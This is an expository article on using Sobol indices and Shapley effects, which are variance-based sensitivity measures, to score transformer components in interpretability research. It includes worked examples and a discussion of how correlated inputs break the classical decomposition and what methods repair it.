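# Sobol Indices and Shapley Effects as Importance Scores for Neural Network Components

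## What are network components, and what do Sobol indices measure?

Sobol indices are numbers between zero and one that divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. Engineers use them to decide which of a model's many uncertain inputs to measure more closely, for example in computer models of river floods or aircraft wings. Shapley effects also divide the variance among inputs, but by a rule from game theory. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) gave a way to estimate how sensitive a function is to any chosen group of its variables, and much of global sensitivity analysis now builds on it.

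Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, have a similar problem. A language model has many internal parts, and they want a number for each part that measures how much it matters to some behaviour. A few have used the engineers' formulas. For example, *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) gives Sobol-style scores to the layers of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Whether such a score means the same thing for a layer as for the width of a river depends on what the parts of a network are and what the formulas require of the things they score.

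### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice: first the output of an attention module, then the output of a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

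$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Follow the recursion back to the start and the final stream turns out to be a sum: the token vectors plus the output of every attention module and every MLP on the way up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of small transformers on this sum. The stream itself computes nothing, they point out. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

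An attention module consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and adds a linear function of the result to the stream at the current position. Heads therefore carry information from one token to another. Heads within a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

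An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher scores as a unit, and its activation is the vector or number it computes on a given input. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the network. Guo and colleagues divide GPT-2 small into 24 components, one attention module and one MLP for each of its twelve layers. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) divides an image-classifying transformer into 82,944 components, each a single row of a weight matrix.

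### Ablation, patching and attribution

To score anything, one first needs a number to explain. A language model's output is a long list of logits, one unnormalised score for each token in the vocabulary, so researchers usually boil it down to the logit margin between a right answer and a wrong one:

$$Y(x) = \text{logit}(\text{correct} \mid x) - \text{logit}(\text{foil} \mid x).$$

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", this could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Another much-studied task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this margin with the probability of the right answer and recommended the margin, partly because probability can miss components that push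 against the right answer. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

A crude way to find out what a component does is ablation, which means setting its activation to a fixed value, often zero, and seeing how $Y$ changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the component's average over a dataset slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for the network. Shah and colleagues caution that, with either value, "ablation is not removal", because the later layers still receive a value in the component's place, and it may be one that no ordinary prompt would produce.

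Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it produced on another prompt, the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one MLP's output with the saved one. The rest of the network runs from there, and the experimenter measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for every MLP. The choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. A Louvre donor changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of fact the same, whereas using the same sentence in Italian as the donor would locate the components that deal with language.

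Zhang and Nanda run it the other way round, with an activation from the prompt of interest (the "clean" prompt) going into a corrupted version of it, and they put the result on a scale:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the clean margin is 4, the corrupted margin −4 and the patched margin 2, the component's score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means patching this one activation restored the behaviour completely.

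Doing this for every component gives a component attribution, which is a score for each component. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that component attribution relies on much the same techniques as two older practices, scoring the features of an input and scoring the examples in a training set. Shah and colleagues require more of their scores than most. For a given example, the sum of the remaining components' scores must predict the result of ablating any set of components together. If two components interact, no pair of separate scores can correctly predict the results of both the single ablations and the joint one.

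### Where the randomness comes from

A patching score describes one pair of prompts, but a variance requires a distribution of them. A trained network's weights are fixed, and the same prompt always yields the same activations and the same margin, so only the prompt can vary. If $x$ is drawn from a fixed distribution of prompts, such as sentences of the John-and-Mary type with many different names, then each component's activation is a random vector, the margin $Y(x)$ is a random number, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the spread of the margin across prompts. Guo and colleagues set up the problem this way.

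A variance-based score therefore depends on the prompt distribution as well as the component, and a different set of prompts may give a different ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about patching. A component the model would fail without can also have a Sobol index of zero. If it adds exactly the same vector to the stream on every prompt, it cannot account for any variation, although zero ablation will give it a large score.

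### Splitting a function into pieces

Let $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$, where the inputs are independent random variables, so the value of one carries no information about the others. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, distinguishes local from global sensitivity to an input. Local sensitivity is the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to that input at a chosen point, while global sensitivity concerns the behaviour of $f$ over the whole range of its inputs.

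The idea behind the global approach predates computers. Owen's (2016) introductory talk, *Sobol’ Indices*, begins with a table of invented yields for four potato varieties under three fertilisers, modelled on a 1923 study by Fisher and MacKenzie. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser raises yields by 19.4 kg on average, and the third variety lowers them by 17.6 kg, so adding the two effects to the average gives an expected yield of 124.8 kg. The yield in the table is 111.9 kg. The shortfall of 12.9 kg is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for.

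The same bookkeeping works for functions of continuous inputs, with conditional expectations in place of row and column averages. The conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average of $Y$ over all the other inputs when $X_i$ has a known value. It is also the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_i$ alone, if one measures error by its square. Start with the overall mean and define

$$f_\varnothing = \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i] - f_\varnothing, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_\varnothing,$$

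and so on for larger sets, each time subtracting everything that the smaller sets already explain. The pieces add up to the function:

$$Y = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + f_{12\cdots d}(X_1, \dots, X_d).$$

This is called the Hoeffding decomposition, after a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, though many authors call it functional ANOVA. With $d$ inputs it has $2^d$ terms, which is nearly 17 million for $d = 24$.

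The decomposition is useful because its terms are orthogonal, meaning that the average of $f_u f_v$ is zero for any two different sets of inputs $u$ and $v$. By construction, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. Since $u$ and $v$ differ, at least one input belongs to only one of them. When we average over that input first, the factor that doesn't depend on it stays constant and the other averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero. This step requires the inputs to be independent, because it assumes that an input keeps the same distribution whatever values the others take.

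With the cross terms gone, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \sigma_u^2, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f_u).$$

### The indices

Dividing each of those variances by the total variance gives the Sobol indices, $S_u = \sigma_u^2 / \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which are non-negative and sum to one. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of variance that input $i$ explains on its own, and when $u$ contains two or more inputs, $S_u$ is called an interaction index. Sobol′ gives the example of a process in which two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Both first-order indices may be tiny while the interaction index is large, which suggests that compounds containing both elements play an important part.

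Interaction indices are too many to compute one by one, so practice relies on two summaries. The closed Sobol index of a set $u$ is the share of variance explained by knowing all the inputs in it, interactions among them included:

$$S_u^{\text{clos}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_u])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \sum_{v \subseteq u} S_v.$$

The total Sobol index counts every term that involves the set at all. Write $-u$ for the inputs outside $u$; then

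$$T_u = \sum_{v \cap u \neq \varnothing} S_v = 1 - S_{-u}^{\text{clos}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-u})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The last expression gives the plain reading: the share of variance that remains, on average, when every input outside the set is known.

For a single input, the closed index is the first-order index $S_i$, which never exceeds the total index $T_i$. In *Look at the Variance!*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used both to score regions of an image for a classifier and interpreted the gap between them as a measure of interaction. An input acts mostly alone when $S_i$ and $T_i$ are nearly equal, while a large gap means that its effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

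The two indices have different uses. The input with the highest first-order index is the one whose exact value, once known, would reduce the output's variance most on average. Total indices near zero identify inputs that a simpler model could hold constant. Owen reports total indices for the yearly cost of a dyke in a flood model with eight inputs. The year's maximum river flow has the highest, at 0.48. The length of the river stretch has an index below one millionth, so a modeller could fix it at any plausible value. The eight indices add up to about 1.18. Their sum can exceed one because an interaction between two inputs counts in full for both.

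### A worked example

Take three independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and let

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 X_3.$$

The mean of $Y$ is zero. The product $X_2X_3$ has variance $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X_3^2] = 1$ and is uncorrelated with $X_1$, so $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = 2$.

The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$, which has variance 1, so the first-order index of $X_1$ is 1/2. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $X_2\,\mathbb{E}[X_3]$, which is zero because $X_3$ has mean zero. The first-order index of $X_2$ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is that of $X_3$. The best prediction from $X_2$ and $X_3$ together is $X_2X_3$, which has variance 1, so the closed index of the pair is 1/2. Neither variable explains any of this variance alone, so it is all due to their interaction, and $S_{23} = 1/2$. All other interaction indices are zero.

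We compute the total indices by leaving out one input at a time. Without $X_1$, the other two inputs explain half the variance, so $T_1 = 1/2$. Without $X_2$, the inputs $X_1$ and $X_3$ explain only the half that $X_1$ explains alone, so $T_2 = 1/2$, and $T_3 = 1/2$ for the same reason. $X_2$ therefore has the same total index as $X_1$, even though its first-order index is zero.

Transformers compute many products like this one. An attention head multiplies weights by vectors, so if one earlier component changes the weights and another changes the vectors, the two interact much as $X_2$ and $X_3$ do.

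In the same example, holding $X_2$ at a constant $c$, as an ablation would, changes the output to $X_1 + cX_3$. The resulting mean squared error, as a fraction of the original output's variance, is $(1 + c^2)/2$. At $c = 0$, the mean of $X_2$, this is 1/2, which equals the total index of $X_2$. At $c = 2$ it is 5/2, five times the total index. Sobol′ proved that the error is never below the total index, whatever the constant, and that for most values drawn at random it is not many times larger.

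### Sharing out the interaction

First-order indices leave out the contribution of $X_2X_3$, while total indices count it twice, once for each variable. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team, is a third way to assign the credit. Owen gives an example with three workers. Any of them alone would earn 4 million francs; A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. Each worker's Shapley value is the increase in earnings when that worker joins the team, averaged over the six possible orders of joining. A adds 4 million when first, 5 million when joining B, 6 million when joining C, and 4 million when last. Two of the six orders put A first and two put A last, so the average is 4.5 million. B gets 5 million and C gets 5.5 million, so the three values add up to the team's 15 million.

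For a model's inputs, let a set of inputs be "worth" its closed Sobol index. An input's Shapley value in this game is its Shapley effect. In the notation of Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, slightly simplified,

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ S^{\text{clos}}_{P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}} - S^{\text{clos}}_{P_i(\pi)} \right],$$

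where the sum runs over all $d!$ orderings $\pi$ of the inputs and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the whole, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in two games add when one adds the games.

For $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$ the six orderings give these increases:

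| Order of joining | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Whichever of $X_2$ and $X_3$ arrives second collects the whole interaction, and each of them arrives second half the time. The Shapley effects are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and they sum to one. The even split is no accident of the example. For independent inputs, as Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, set out, the formula reduces to

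$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{S_u}{|u|},$$

so an input keeps its own first-order share and gets an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. It follows that the Shapley effect always lies between the first-order index and the total index.

### The assumption of independence

Sobol indices assume that inputs vary independently. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) identifies this requirement as a major limitation of these measures, and it is a problem for engineers whenever physical or safety constraints make their inputs dependent. Network components don't meet the requirement, because a single prompt sets every activation and later components compute their activations from the outputs of earlier ones. Changing one name in the prompt changes the activations of the early MLPs, the heads that take their input from the same stream, and the layers above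 them. The averaging step in the orthogonality proof requires one component's activation to vary freely while the others stay fixed, and no set of ordinary prompts can provide that. This leaves open what a Sobol index measures when components vary together.

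## What happens to Sobol indices when inputs are correlated?

A simple sum shows the problem. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs have a standard normal distribution and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.8. The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6$. The best prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ is $0.8X_1$, so the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $1.8X_1$. This prediction has variance 3.24, so the closed index of $X_1$ is $3.24/3.6 = 0.9$, and by symmetry $X_2$ has the same closed index. When $X_2$ is known, the variance left in $X_1$, and therefore in $Y$, is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The total index of each input is therefore $0.36/3.6 = 0.1$.

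Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give formulas for any linear function of two Gaussian inputs. For this sum they reduce to

$$S_i^{\text{clos}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1-\rho}{2}, \qquad S_{12} = 1 - S_1^{\text{clos}} - S_2^{\text{clos}} = -\rho.$$

The interaction index comes out at −0.8. No share of variance can be negative, and this function has no interaction to begin with.

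With a correlation of −0.8, the two inputs mostly cancel and the variance of $Y$ is only 0.4. Knowing $X_1$ now gives the prediction $0.2X_1$, which explains 0.1 of the variance, while fixing $X_2$ leaves 0.9 of it. These two values are swapped from the previous case, and the "interaction" is now +0.8. This failure is arguably worse, because an analyst who saw only the indices would find them plausible.

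Each closed and total index still has the meaning its definition gives it. In the first case, for example, knowing $X_1$ does explain 90% of the variance. But the indices no longer divide the variance among separate pieces of the function. The formula for the interaction piece gives $Y - 1.8X_1 - 1.8X_2 = -0.8(X_1 + X_2)$, which is a rescaled copy of $Y$. Its variance is 0.64 of the total, whereas subtracting the two closed indices from one gives −0.8. With independent inputs, these two calculations agree. *Hoeffding HDMR, Sobol’ HDMR and the Shapley Value* (Mara, 2025) points out that Hoeffding's formula still defines a unique set of terms when inputs are dependent, but the terms are no longer orthogonal.

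When inputs are correlated, the gap between the total and first-order indices also no longer measures interaction. If $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example, $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, then by the formulas of Iooss and Prieur, the first-order index of $X_3$ rises from 0 to 0.32 and its total index falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, even though $X_3$ affects the output only through its product with $X_2$.

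### Shares that include covariance

One repair keeps the idea of splitting the function into pieces but relaxes what the pieces must satisfy. Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 required orthogonality only between nested sets. The piece for a set $u$ must average to zero given the inputs in any smaller set inside $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_u(X_u) \mid X_v] = 0 \quad \text{for every } v \subsetneq u.$$

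Under this condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, the interaction piece of $X_1$ and $X_2$ contains nothing that either input could predict alone, but the separate pieces for $X_1$ and $X_2$ may correlate with each other. In the sum above, the separate pieces are $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the interaction is correctly zero.

Let $Y = X_1X_2$, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation 1/2. If the inputs were independent, all of the variance would come from their interaction. With this correlation, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1] = X_1^2/2$, so $X_1$ alone helps predict the product. Solving the conditions gives each input $X_i$ a main effect of $0.4(X_i^2 - 1)$ and an interaction with only 36% of the variance. The amount of interaction in a function therefore depends on the distribution of its inputs as well as on its formula.

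Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that such a decomposition exists and is unique for a wider class of distributions than Stone and Hooker had covered. They also turned it into indices. Since the pieces can correlate, each set's share includes covariances as well as a variance:

$$S_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta_u) + \sum_v \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_u, \eta_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

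where $v$ runs over the non-empty sets that neither contain $u$ nor lie inside it. These shares always sum to one. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$ each input gets $(1 + 0.8)/3.6 = 0.5$, and at a correlation of −0.8 each gets $(1 - 0.8)/0.4$, which is again 0.5.

Chastaing and colleagues tested the new indices on $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ with correlated inputs, using repeated simulations of 1,000 observations each. An existing method for estimating the classical indices gave 0.64 and 0.65 for the two inputs and 0.41 for their interaction, a total of 1.7. The new indices were 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, a total of 1. Covariance with the other input contributed 0.14 to each input's index.

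Unfortunately the shares can be negative. Let $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$, again with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 0.25 - 0.8 = 0.45$, and the covariance between the pieces $X_1$ and $-0.5X_2$ is −0.4. The shares are

$$\frac{1 - 0.4}{0.45} = 1.33 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.25 - 0.4}{0.45} = -0.33.$$

A sensible interpretation is that the second term tends to offset the first, and deleting it from the formula would raise the output's variance from 0.45 to 1. But $X_1$ cannot account for 133% of the variance, and someone who discards the lowest-ranked input would discard $X_2$, which matters a lot.

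In this example, the classical closed and total indices of $X_1$ are both 0.8, those of $X_2$ are both 0.2, and the computed interaction is exactly zero. An additive function with independent inputs could have the same indices, so equal closed and total indices are not evidence that the inputs are independent.

The other difficulty is the assumption about the distribution. Stone and Hooker required the inputs to fill a box, with a joint density that stays between two positive constants. Chastaing and colleagues replaced this with a condition on every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, $u$ and the rest: for some constant $M$ with $0 < M \le 1$,

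$$p(x) \ge M \, p_u(x_u) \, p_{-u}(x_{-u}).$$

The condition requires that any values the two groups take separately also occur together, with at least a fixed fraction of the density they would have if the groups were independent. Some mixtures of Gaussians satisfy it. A pair of correlated, jointly Gaussian inputs does not. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, a very high value of one input occurs with a very low value of the other far less often than it would under independence, and the ratio of the actual density to the independent one falls to zero in the tails. The decomposition of $X_1 + X_2$ is still valid for these inputs, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

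### Making the inputs independent first

Thierry Mara and Stefano Tarantola instead transform the inputs into independent variables and apply the ordinary theory to those, an approach Iooss and Prieur describe in detail. They choose an order for the inputs, then use the Rosenblatt transform to replace the first with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, the third with its cumulative probability given the first two, and so on. The new variables are independent and uniform, and for continuous inputs one can recover the original values from them.

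In the Gaussian example there is a simpler version. Write $X_2 = 0.8X_1 + 0.6Z$, where $Z$ is standard normal and independent of $X_1$. Then

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 = 1.8X_1 + 0.6Z,$$

and the shares are $3.24/3.6 = 0.9$ for $X_1$ and $0.36/3.6 = 0.1$ for $Z$, the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ cannot predict. If $X_2$ goes first, it gets the 0.9. This explains the two odd numbers with which the section began. An input's closed index is its share when it comes first in the order and takes credit for everything it has in common with the others. Its total index is what it adds when it comes last.

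Mara and Tarantola define four indices for each input. The two "full" indices are computed with the input first in the transformation order, so they include the effects of its dependence on the other inputs. The two "independent" indices are computed with the input last and exclude those effects. Each pair has a first-order index, which measures what the transformed variable explains alone, and a total index, which adds its interactions with the other transformed variables. The full first-order index equals the classical first-order index, and the independent total index equals the classical total index. The linear example has no interactions, so both full indices are 0.9 and both independent indices are 0.1.

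None of these indices can be negative, and together they distinguish cases that a single index could not. Suppose that $Y = X_1$, so the function ignores $X_2$, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8. The full first-order index of $X_2$ is 0.64 and its independent total index is 0. Measuring $X_2$ alone would therefore tell an engineer a good deal about the output, but it would add nothing if the engineer already knew $X_1$.

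The transform requires choosing an order for the inputs. With $d$ inputs there are $d!$ possible orders, and Mara states that neither the transform nor the decomposition it produces is unique unless the inputs are independent. The choice is less arbitrary when some inputs precede others, as the early layers of a network precede the late ones. Even then, giving the first input all the credit for what it shares with the rest is a convention. One way to avoid choosing is to average over every order, which leads to Shapley effects. The transform also requires each input's conditional distribution given the others, or a good approximation to it. Iooss and Prieur call the estimation of the two indices that go beyond the classical pair "rather cumbersome", since it takes a separate transform for each input.

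### Oblique projections

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, returned to splitting the function itself and looked for weaker assumptions. They treat each random quantity as a vector, with correlation as the cosine of the angle between two of them. The conditional expectation of $Y$ given $X_1$ is then the orthogonal projection of $Y$ onto the functions of $X_1$. In this example $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated, so their vectors are not at right angles, and this projection of $Y = X_1 + X_2$ is $1.8X_1$, which includes part of $X_2$. An oblique projection instead moves $Y$ parallel to the other pieces, here along $X_2$, and gives exactly $X_1$.

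This works if the inputs meet two assumptions. The first is "non-perfect functional dependence". For a group of inputs $A$, let $\sigma_A$ be the collection of events that one can settle by knowing $X_A$. The assumption is that, for any two groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\sigma_A \cap \sigma_B = \sigma_{A \cap B}.$$

If each of two groups of inputs is enough on its own to determine whether an event happened, then the inputs they share are also enough. If the groups share no inputs, this is possible only for events with probability zero or one.

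Il Idrissi and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, under this assumption, if neither of the groups $A$ and $B$ contains the other, there is no function $T$ such that $X_B = T(X_A)$ with probability one. This rules out any input that is an exact function of the others, and neural networks have many such inputs. Some such rule is necessary because if $X_2$ always equalled $X_1$, then $X_1 + X_2$, $2X_1$ and $3X_1 - X_2$ would all be the same output, and there would be no unique way to split it. The assumption also rules out more than exact functions. For example, it fails when two inputs always have the same sign but are otherwise unrelated, because either input alone determines whether the shared sign is positive, even though neither determines the other's value.

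The second assumption, "non-degenerate stochastic dependence", limits how strong the dependence may be. For two groups $A$ and $B$, let $c(A,B)$ be the largest correlation between any function of $X_A$ and any function of $X_B$, after removing whatever can be computed from $X_A$ alone and also from $X_B$ alone. The matrix $\Delta$ has a row and a column for each of the $2^d$ groups, with ones on the diagonal and $-c(A,B)$ everywhere else. The assumption is that $\Delta$ is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive.

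For two Gaussian inputs, the second assumption is mild. The only non-zero off-diagonal entry of $\Delta$ is $-|\rho|$, so the smallest eigenvalue is $1 - |\rho|$, which is positive unless the correlation is perfect. The pair that failed Chastaing and colleagues' density condition therefore satisfies this one. Il Idrissi and colleagues call both assumptions "fairly reasonable", but the second quickly becomes stricter as inputs are added. If every pair among $d$ Gaussian inputs has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the part of $\Delta$ that concerns single inputs has $1 - (d-1)\rho$ as an eigenvalue, so $\rho$ must be below $1/(d-1)$. That limit is 0.5 for three inputs and about 0.04 for the 24 components that Guo and colleagues score in GPT-2 small. This condition, too, is only sufficient, so a decomposition may exist where it fails.

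The pieces are again hierarchically orthogonal, so negative shares still occur. Il Idrissi and colleagues report each share in two parts. The structural contribution is the variance of the piece, and the correlative contribution is the sum of its covariances with the other pieces. For $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$, the structural contributions are 1 and 0.25, and the correlative contribution is −0.4 for each. I think most readers would find these four numbers easier to interpret than the shares 1.33 and −0.33.

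They also propose a second pair of indices, meant to separate interaction from dependence. For interaction, they compute ordinary Sobol indices under the product distribution, which keeps each input's marginal distribution but makes the inputs independent. For dependence, they measure how far the oblique projection is from the orthogonal projection onto the same set of pieces. In the example $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with correlation 0.8, the oblique projection is $X_1$ and the orthogonal projection is $1.8X_1$. Their difference has variance 0.64, and the variance would be the same if the correlation were −0.8. This measure is zero for every group only when the inputs are independent.

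### Computing the decomposition

In 2023, Il Idrissi and colleagues named estimation as the first main obstacle to using this approach. Many regression methods can estimate conditional expectations, but no comparable method existed for oblique projections. Much of the progress since then has come from restricting the kind of function or input.

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) deals with tree ensembles, which are models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree splits the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box. TreeHFD extends each tree's splits into a full grid and represents the decomposition with pieces that are constant on each grid cell. This leaves a finite list of unknown numbers, which the algorithm finds by least squares, penalising both violations of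 hierarchical orthogonality and any difference between the sum of the pieces and the tree. It needs a sample of data but no formula for the distribution. The amount of computation grows linearly with the sample size but exponentially with the depth of the trees, and by default the algorithm includes interactions between at most two inputs.

Bénard tested the method on six Gaussian inputs, each pair with a correlation of 1/2, and a function made of a sine wave and two products. These inputs violate the second assumption of Il Idrissi and colleagues, under which the maximum correlation would be 0.2, but one can still write the decomposition down exactly. The estimated pieces had mean squared errors of 0.04 or less. TreeSHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, had errors of up to 0.35 against the same pieces, though it was not designed to estimate them. On nine public datasets with between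 4 and 81 inputs, main effects and pairwise terms reproduced the tree models to within 3% of the output variance.

Other work has found explicit formulas for the decomposition. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) ​give a single function for each set of inputs when all inputs are zero or one, leaving only one coefficient per set to find. They applied this to the input features of four small neural networks. Main effects, with pairs in three of the four cases, reproduced between 66% and 93% of the variance of the networks' outputs, in about two minutes at most on a laptop. The decomposition is unique only if every combination of zeros and ones has some probability. When some combinations never occur, many decompositions fit equally well, and the method selects one by penalising large coefficients. In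 *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an explicit basis for continuous inputs, under the old requirement of a density between two positive constants on a box. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) goes further for categorical inputs by allowing functional dependencies among them, but in general the coefficients are not unique and the method favours the simplest set.

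*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) describes the application closest to the inside of a network. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "beak", and then classifies it from the scores alone. The scores come from a pretrained vision-language model and are correlated. Most such models take a weighted sum of the scores, which allows correlated concepts to compensate for one another, so irrelevant concepts can end up in the model. Bénard and colleagues instead fitted tree ensembles to the scores, decomposed the ensembles with TreeHFD and kept the concepts whose pieces of the decomposition had the largest variance.

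To test the selection, they added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed those of real concepts with noise. With about five concepts per class, these irrelevant concepts made up 42% to 78% of the concepts the linear models selected on six datasets. With TreeHFD they made up 4% or less on five datasets and 24% on the sixth, a set of 200 bird species with few images of each. Accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.61 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but fell from 0.44 to 0.40 on the bird dataset. This is good evidence that the decomposition can handle correlated quantities computed by a network. However, the concept scores were inputs to a new model, and the theorem behind the selection assumes a density bounded away from zero. Where a grid cell contains no data, TreeHFD copies the value of a neighbouring cell, so it gives an answer even when the data do not determine one.

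### Which repair to choose

The methods disagree even on two-input linear functions:

| Function and correlation | Input | Closed index | Total index | Variance-plus-covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$, 0.8 | either | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 + X_2$, −0.8 | either | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 - 0.5X_2$, 0.8 | $X_1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| | $X_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| $X_1$ alone, 0.8 | $X_1$ | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
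| | $X_2$ | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The generalised decomposition is the better choice for someone who wants to know how a function combines its inputs. Its interaction terms are zero when the function is additive, and an input that the function ignores gets an index of zero. Iooss and Prieur repeat two objections from Owen and Prieur, that the indices can be negative and that the method requires strong restrictions on the input distribution. The first seems less serious to me, since a negative covariance is a fact about the function and its inputs, and one can report it separately from the variance. The restrictions are harder to avoid, because without them there may be no single decomposition to estimate.

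The closed and total indices need none of these methods because they are well defined for any joint distribution. They can help an analyst decide which input to measure and identify one that adds nothing to the rest, but they can't be read as shares of the total variance. Another option, which avoids all three drawbacks, is to treat each block of correlated inputs as a single input and compute ordinary Sobol indices for the blocks. If the blocks are independent of one another, the classical theory holds in full. However, this approach can't rank the inputs within a block, and when every input is correlated with every other, there is only one block, with an index of 1.

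## How do Shapley effects divide credit among correlated inputs?

Shapley effects divide credit among correlated inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, whereas treating the inputs as one block gives only their combined credit. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, each input accounts for 0.9 of the output variance when added first and 0.1 when added last, so its Shapley effect is 0.5. With a correlation of −0.8, the two numbers swap and the average is still 0.5.

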